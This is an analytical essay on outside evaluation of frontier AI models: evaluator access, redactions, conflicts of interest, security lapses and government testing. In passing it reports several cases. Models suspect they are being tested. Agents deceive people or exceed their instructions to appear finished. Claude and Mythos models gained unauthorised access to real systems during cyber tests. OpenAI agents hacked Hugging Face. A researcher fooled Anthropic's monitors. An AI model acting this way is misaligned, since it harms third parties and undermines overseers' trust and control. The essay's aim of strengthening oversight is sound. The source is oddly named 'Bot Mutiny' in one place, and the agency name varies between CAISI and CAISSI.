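An outside evaluator sees only what a developer agrees to show, and often has to let the developer edit the resulting report. Anthropic could have refused METR's eleven-week review, for example, and no grant would have changed that. The British and American government testing bodies also mostly depend on developers' consent, and their governments can decide what these bodies publish.

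### What each level of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how far into the model an evaluator can look, how much the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. Generous access in one respect can be of little use without the others. For example, an evaluator who can inspect everything for three days may learn less than one who can only query the model for a month.

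The lowest level of access is the public interface, the chat window or API that customers use. Evaluators can use it to test whether the product will help a malicious customer, and METR can use it to measure a model's time horizon. But this testing happens after release, so any danger the evaluator finds is already in a product on sale. Safeguards may also hide an ability that somebody will later unlock, and rate limits may keep the sample too small for a reliable result.

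An evaluator who tests a model before release can warn the developer in time to fix problems. Most pre-release access is "black-box", meaning the evaluator can send questions and read answers but cannot look inside the model. Testing a version without refusal training shows roughly what the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards. Evaluators who can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, can often tell whether it failed a task or declined to do it.

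Asking questions is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). With "grey-box" access, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and so estimate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. Evaluators may also train the model on their own data to bring out abilities that prompting missed. "White-box" access also lets them see all of the model's internal calculations, which may reveal behaviour that never appears in its answers. Developers have reason to be careful about granting such access, since even the word probabilities can help a rival work out a model's size and design.

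Time with a model matters just as much. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so UK AISI's government status evidently did not get it more time. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious flaws, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

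Even a month of testing may not show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise, so evaluators also need records of its real work.

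Companies release some models late or never. In July 2026 Anthropic's most capable model was for internal use only, so a test timed to a product launch would have missed it. Access to internal models also lets an evaluator examine how a company's own agents could harm it, such as by sabotaging its research or running without permission.

Evaluators can use training data, training records and logs to learn how a model came to behave as it does and what it has already done. Brundage and colleagues call access to these materials "outside-the-box" access. They wrote in January that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, chains of thought or even basic documentation.

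Preparing logs for an outsider can itself uncover a problem. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missing batch in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic might not have looked again if no outsider had been due to read the logs.

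Finally, evaluators can interview staff to understand the documents. Engineers can tell them why the company chose a threshold, whether anyone follows a written rule, and which internal measurements they trust. But engineers may be mistaken, or cautious because their employer will read the report, so interviews work best alongside the logs.

Evaluators don't need all of this access for every model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability calls for grey-box access and substantial information. They would keep full access mainly for models with a step change in ability, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

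### When money can make up for missing access

A donor can buy an evaluator more queries and computing power, but cannot buy access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied how far queries and computing power can replace that access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out simulated audits, and varied how much internal access each probe had, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

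For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. An evaluator with a good budget could do this audit well from outside.

By contrast, access to the model's internals was decisive when the probe had to catch a developer who cheated by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the model's first hidden layer was crucial, while extra queries and larger probes helped modestly. For kinds of lies that the probes had not been trained on, larger probes helped, but deeper access did not always help.

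The group-treatment and cheating audits used thousands of tiny models built for the purpose, and "compute" meant the size of the probe, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters. A donor therefore cannot use the results to estimate how much spending on computing would offset a refusal by OpenAI. But the cheating experiment suggests that grants for extra queries are of little use if the company controls the answers and is willing to falsify them, so money replaces access best when the developer is honest.

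### What METR saw in 2026

METR had its broadest access while preparing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies involved, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let it read their internal models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used them and how the companies monitored them.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, it ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. According to METR's progress report, agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

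To assess agents' motives, METR drew on incidents that companies had reported to it privately, as well as public reports and cheating in its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

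The assessment of opportunity depended most on confidential information. METR concluded that companies could probably catch misbehaviour by reading their models' reasoning. It based this partly on the models' architecture, which kept them from reasoning at length without writing it down, and on the companies' assurance that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Nobody could establish either point through a public interface. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort, although monitors that covered the researcher's own notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

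METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what readers of the public versions miss. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. It then published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. So an evaluator with no formal power could get a company to revise its argument.

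Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less evidence for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because they read only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models had limited abilities. They considered the report itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an official with only the public report would have been too reassured.

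METR's assessment of November 5 examined one question in more depth, whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that its scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it had to rely heavily on data the company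 supplied.

The private data still made a difference. Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

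METR could publish these conclusions freely, but it had to withhold most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also admitted that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss more serious because another expert might have read it differently.

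The conclusion still led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Chan and Huamani (2026) observed in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public had until then learned about the technology and its risks mainly from the companies. A conclusion from METR is an improvement on that, even with the best evidence missing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

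### Who edits the report

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies were privately asking for a good deal of control, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the talks.

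The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would make it harder for one team to compare developers.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports but usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made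 large cuts.

Anthropic announced its new terms on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would have the same kind of access as employees. The company compared this arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four embedded assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two specialise in examining how models work internally. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

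The companies' terms in 2026 varied more than their promises did:

| Work | What the evaluators could see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | No veto, but each company could remove its own information or leave without public notice |
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI, August | Evidence on seven agreed questions | Could redact any non-public information |
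| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |
| Anthropic's new terms for METR | Access like an employee's for six people | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| OpenAI's new terms | An agreed scope for each assessor | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

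The August inquiry concerned OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had a broad right to redact, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from removals noted in the text, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The short visit and the list of questions probably limited the inquiry more than the redactions did.

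In principle, a veto is worse than a right to redact, but Anthropic used neither on the October review and redacted heavily on the November assessment. This was probably because the material differed. Anthropic had already written a risk report that it could discuss in public, whereas a study of how fast its research is moving needs data that a competitor would want. Even "narrow" redactions could remove most of the evidence in a study like that. A donor should therefore ask which questions an evaluator plans to investigate, as well as what its contract says.

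Evaluators can also leave material out of their reports before anyone else edits them. METR acknowledged leaving some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It had also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though such comparisons would have been useful to a ministry deciding whose models to buy.

### Whether a small organisation can keep secrets

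The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, which it considered near misses.

In March, a researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's AI-written app silently switched off the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits.

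The key gave access only to public models, and the developer had provided the credits for free. METR failed to notice partly because the credits were free, so it had no bill to check and no way to set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were also used to running huge tests that produced odd error messages.

In May, attackers used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. METR learned of the campaign from a tip. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database included some output from sensitive models that should not have been stored there. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or saw anything private.

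METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. Its practice of keeping the most sensitive material behind separate barriers worked in March but partly failed in May. Six months before the disclosure, METR (2026) had described a sensible policy of regular access reviews, automated alerts and a security audit at least once a year, but this policy did not prevent basic mistakes.

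METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones, and it plans to add a full-time security engineer. Donors can pay for such measures, which may help an evaluator get deeper access because a developer that trusts its security has one less reason to refuse. By the earlier estimate, an extra engineer would cost METR less than $500,000 a year. But a security engineer can't stop evaluators from remembering one company's secrets when they work at another.

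When evaluators work at the developer's offices, files are less likely to be stolen because the data can stay in the building, but the developer has more control over what the evaluators see. A government institute can use classified systems and get advice from intelligence agencies, so it should be better at keeping secrets, but there is too little public information about security at UK AISI or CAISI to check.

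### What the American and British governments can see

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a broader voluntary framework that could give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 business days, roughly the minimum in the EU's code. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

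The administration soon stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

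Export controls let officials stop a company from distributing a model, but don't give them the right to read its training records or interview its engineers. Even so, a company that has been barred from distributing its best model for 19 days will probably hesitate to refuse an official who asks to see the next one. METR cannot threaten to block a model, and its own access probably depends partly on the government. In its security disclosure, METR listed models with government restrictions on access among those it treats as sensitive.

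The American government says much less than METR about what it finds. CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the framework. METR, by contrast, published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

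Britain's institute has less power and is more open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

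UK AISI published a report on this in August and no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. In October it published a further investigation at the same time as Anthropic published its own. The episode embarrassed both, which shows that a government body will sometimes publish bad news about a company and about itself. AISI also has a larger budget than METR, and this did not prevent the accident.

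It is unclear whether UK AISI could have published the same report if ministers had objected. Its access is also vulnerable to foreign politics, as the White House's request to American developers in September showed. A British law requiring access might have helped, but it would have left Anthropic and OpenAI facing conflicting demands from two governments, one of which could take their products off the market.

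### Access that a company can withdraw

When Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access, he cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison is seriously flawed because a bank cannot dismiss examiners whose questions it dislikes.

If Anthropic expelled METR, it would break a public promise, journalists would ask what it was hiding, and legislators considering a bill such as the FRONTIER Act would have a new argument for passing it. Those consequences may be enough to protect METR's access in an ordinary year. They are less likely to be enough when access matters most, which is when METR is about to report something that could cost Anthropic months of sales.

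Voluntary access has still produced more public information about frontier companies than any law has. With Anthropic's cooperation, METR's researcher spent three weeks attacking the company's monitors. A legal demand may produce only the documents that a company's lawyers think it requires. A legal right to access, such as the EU's, is therefore unlikely to replace cooperation. Its main value is that it preserves a minimum level of access if a company stops cooperating.

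The strongest reason for wanting that minimum is that companies with something to hide are more likely to withdraw. Suppose that one company in ten has a serious hidden problem. Half of those companies would pull out of an assessment, while 5% of the others would pull out for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff time. These numbers are invented, but with them the chance that a company has a serious problem, given that it has pulled out, is

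(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

A regulator who knew about the withdrawal would have good reason to investigate. If the withdrawal stayed secret, the regulator would still put the chance at 10%.

METR's pilot allowed companies to withdraw without public notice. The four companies it named stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out. A donor could require the evaluator to announce any withdrawal as a condition of the grant, which would cost almost nothing and make voluntary access a better warning system. Some companies might then refuse to take part, but if the evaluator also published the list of companies it had invited, officials could at least see which ones had declined and examine those first.

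## Independence from companies, donors and politicians

An evaluator can face pressure from several sources. Developers decide whether it gets access to their models again. Donors or investors pay its salaries. Its staff belong to a small profession whose members often move between evaluators, AI companies and government, so they may be judging a friend or a future employer. Politicians can cut a public body's budget, dismiss its director or stop it from publishing.

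Every evaluator faces at least one of these pressures. UK AISI, for example, doesn't need donors, but it relies on developers' goodwill and hires from the same profession as METR. A donor should therefore ask which pressure a grant would relieve and whether it would add another.

### METR's money and free models

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. While raising money for METR, Beth Barnes described a looser rule, which let it accept gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. An evaluator that got 49% of its money from staff at the companies it assessed would have struggled to convince people that it was independent.

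METR's current rule, as worded, still seems to allow gifts from people who have left Anthropic or OpenAI but kept their shares. Those people could become some of the richest donors interested in AI safety.

METR also uses the companies' models for free, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives. SE Gyges objects that refusing cash means little when METR accepts tokens worth millions of dollars, since tokens are these companies' main product. In METR's security breach in March, the attacker used about $600,000 in free credits over three weeks without METR noticing, which gives some idea of the amounts involved. At that rate, a year's use would cost over $10 million, more than METR spent in 2024. METR's own use may be much lower but is clearly worth a lot.

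If a donor paid the normal price for METR's tokens, no company could punish METR by ending a discount, and its work on time horizons would depend much less on developers. METR would still need developers to give it access to unreleased models.

### Who owns shares in Anthropic

Gyges also argues that METR's donors are too close to Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in AI safety, are investors in Anthropic, and Gyges believes some of their money reaches METR indirectly.

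The claim about the investment is correct. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first large funding round lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, among the investors. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money through Good Ventures. According to Forbes, they have since moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, so they should not profit personally.

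The evidence that their money reaches METR is weaker. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported the Alignment Research Center in 2022, while METR was still part of it. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, but admits there is no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. METR's list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others".

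METR's list does include money linked to two other investors in the same round. Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR has received donations on that fund's recommendation. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation he set up with his wife, supports METR. Both men may have sold their shares since. The list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of METR's budget comes from people with a stake in Anthropic.

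An owner who puts shares in a charity no longer profits from them personally, but the charity still benefits from a higher share price. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares that it plans to sell to pay for grants. If a damning report from METR lowered the share price by 5%, the foundation would have $50 million less to give away, about six times METR's spending in 2024. A METR researcher seems very unlikely to soften a finding for this reason, but the foundation's staff might become less keen on an evaluator whose reports kept costing the foundation money.

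A new donor with no shares in AI companies would therefore help METR's independence more than one who gave the same amount but owned some. METR could also publish how much each large donor gives and ask about their holdings. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, does not require this in its independence standard, AEF-1, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

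### A small profession

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, published by Axios in September, that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety research. One of the lead investigators of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR.

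METR told Axios that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing matters, but under a strict conflict rule, it would also matter when he and OpenAI began discussing the job. In a more general defence, AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

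The field is so small that a donor who chose a government institute over METR to avoid METR's circle would still find members of it there. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. An old version of METR's website lists him as an adviser, along with Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

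METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the rules for accountants, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. A donor could easily fund this review, which would be useful whatever its findings.

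METR had partly answered this criticism before Gyges made it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight". METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. This defence was reasonable when METR mainly developed tests, but it is less convincing now that six METR staff work inside Anthropic, which compares them to bank examiners.

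METR's conflict-of-interest policy sets a good test. Staff should write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, quotes the policy in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) and thinks the whole network around AI evaluation fails this test. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that checked those companies.

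His more specific complaints are easier to fix. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether anyone on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during its November assessment, but METR could truthfully answer no. The checklist also didn't cover Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that assessed OpenAI. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR disclosed the job talks with Anthropic, so this is a criticism of the standard more than of METR's honesty.

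METR has recently shown that it will criticise a company where its staff have friends. In a METR review that Anthropic could have vetoed, Jurkovic and colleagues called part of the company's risk report far from adequate. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter their conclusions. We can't tell from this whether reviewers without friends at Anthropic would have been harsher.

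The small profession also makes a second evaluator less valuable than it looks. Suppose that each of two evaluators has a 30% chance of missing or playing down a serious problem. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that both do so is

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

Now suppose that half of each evaluator's 30% comes from something they share, such as a donor or a belief common among their friends. The shared cause affects both of them 15% of the time, and otherwise each fails for its own reasons with a chance of 0.15 / 0.85, or about 17.6%. The chance that both fail becomes

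0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176² ≈ 18%

These figures are invented, but they show why a slightly weaker team from outside the circle can sometimes add more than another excellent team from within it. Such a team might come from a university security laboratory or an engineering firm that has never worked on AI safety. A donor would have to pay for the extra time it would need to learn the subject.

### Evaluators with shareholders

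In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the nonprofit that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation. It expected demand for evaluations to keep rising and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. The new company bought Apollo's intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set with an outside valuation firm, so that investors would not get for free what donors had paid for.

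The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round. Another investor in the round, Macroscopic Ventures, had also joined Anthropic's 2021 round under an earlier name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance work and research. A separate team develops products, starting with tools that monitor coding agents.

To protect its purpose, Apollo set aside the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about fast AI progress. The board had three seats at the time. Unless Apollo's rules also give mission directors a veto, the other directors can outvote them, both on a board of three with one mission director and on a later board of six with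 two. Their presence should at least make it harder for investors to change Apollo's purpose without anyone objecting.

Apollo has an unusual conflict of interest because it sells both evaluations and monitoring tools. Frontier companies that buy its evaluations presumably want reassuring results, but alarming results about coding agents would help Apollo sell its monitoring tools. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out.

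Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates, refuses payment that depends on the results, and requires staff with conflicts to step aside. This is closer to how accounting firms operate than to METR's policy of refusing AI companies' money. Epoch AI also takes some company money. According to its *Support us* page, xAI paid for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024.

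An evaluator that charges market rates avoids the implied favour of accepting free tokens, but it then has a customer it could lose. This matters more when that customer provides a larger share of its revenue. A donor can still support Apollo's research, preferably through a grant restricted to a published study, because an unrestricted gift could subsidise a commercial product.

Scale AI's independence changed much more abruptly. In February 2025 it presented its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute as a way for "independent entities" to do the technical testing. In June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. The shares carried no votes, but Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using Scale. Google presumably didn't want a supplier partly owned by a competitor to learn how it was training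 its models.

Scale kept working for the government after Meta's purchase, when it produced the DualChem test with CAISSI. A chemistry test with fixed questions leaves little room for favouritism, particularly if officials can rerun it. Judging whether Meta's or Google's safeguards were adequate would leave more. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial ties between an auditor and the developer it audits would stop Scale from auditing Meta but would not, by itself, stop it from auditing Google.

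Other evaluators have the same problem on a smaller scale. Goodfire is an embedded assessor at OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not disqualify Goodfire for it. American heart associations are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

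People in the field disagree about which business ties should disqualify an evaluator. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks instead that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, so it appears to fail the forum's condition, but it is so large that losing Anthropic's business would barely affect it. METR, by contrast, has no commercial contract to lose but has a strong need for access.

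### CAISSI and the White House

Public money protects CAISSI from donors and shareholders. It did not protect it from the administration in 2026.

After the centre lost two directors in a few months, the head of NIST also became its acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News.

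Meanwhile, the White House was taking more control. Around April, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

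Critics fear that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. The administration has asked AI companies to police themselves, and a report that a company was doing so badly would embarrass both the company and the administration. The White House also decides which companies may use some frontier models. If it controls the tests too, it could use a bad result against a company it dislikes and ignore one about a company it favours, and outsiders could not detect this without published reports.

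However, working close to politicians might give government testers more influence, and three testers near Kratsios might have more than thirty in a neglected office at NIST. UK AISI's letter to Andy Burnham mattered because a prime minister read it. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Supporters hope the move will also give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs with a budget of $10 million.

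Influence of this kind is useful only if the officials can report bad news. The White House could make that more credible by letting the centre publish its reports, including those on American models, on a fixed schedule, and by appointing a director for a set term. As of early November it had done neither. A donor can't buy either protection, though advocates could ask Congress to require both when it next considers the centre's budget. A fellow sent to the centre before then would add to its technical skill but not its independence.

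British officials face a milder version of the problem. UK AISI is part of the department that also tries to attract AI investment. In February 2025, ministers renamed the institute and, on the same day, the department announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services. The institute has since published embarrassing findings about Anthropic's models, so the partnership evidently hasn't silenced it. Still, a minister who wanted a new data centre would have an obvious reason to ask the institute for a gentler summary of its findings.

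### Fellows whom donors pay

Donors can also influence the government from within. In March 2022, Politico's *A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office* reported that Eric Schmidt's charity, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of the White House science office. More than a dozen people in the office of about 140 had some association with Schmidt. The office's lawyers had raised concerns because Schmidt had financial interests in the technologies the office dealt with.

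The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technologists in government, faced a similar complaint in 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies that worked on AI. Critics thought the fellows drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards speculative catastrophes. They also argued that the licensing rules some in this network favoured would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Horizon denied using its fellows to promote a policy agenda.

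Later that year Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If safety donors stopped funding fellows because of the controversy, congressional offices would still need technical help and might get more of it from the industry they oversee.

None of these stories shows that a fellow changed a law on a donor's instructions, but they do show that a fellowship is harder for the public to scrutinize than a grant to METR. METR publishes its conclusions under its own name, and anyone can look up some of its donors before deciding how far to trust it. A fellow's advice goes into a senator's speech or an agency's memo, where the public can't see who wrote it or who paid. The conflict is also less obvious to the fellow, who may share the donor's views and have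 been selected partly for that reason.

Several precautions would help:

- The host office chooses the fellow, and the donor has no say in the placement.
- The fellowship publishes each fellow's name, office and funders.
- Money comes from a pool, so that no single donor pays for a particular person.
- Fellows stay out of decisions about companies in which their funders have invested.

The last rule would be awkward to apply in this field. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from people who had invested in Anthropic, so a fellow it supported might have to avoid much of the frontier AI work that the fellowship was meant to support. A donor without such investments could fund the same fellow with fewer restrictions. Schmidt has helped to fund both evaluators and government staff, so comparing the two groups isn't enough.

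### An experiment with pollution auditors

Most evidence about auditors' independence comes from scandals, which can't show how often auditors mislead without being caught. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this directly in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The state required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The researchers and the regulator took 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years. It changed several things at once:

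- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors knew that they might.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

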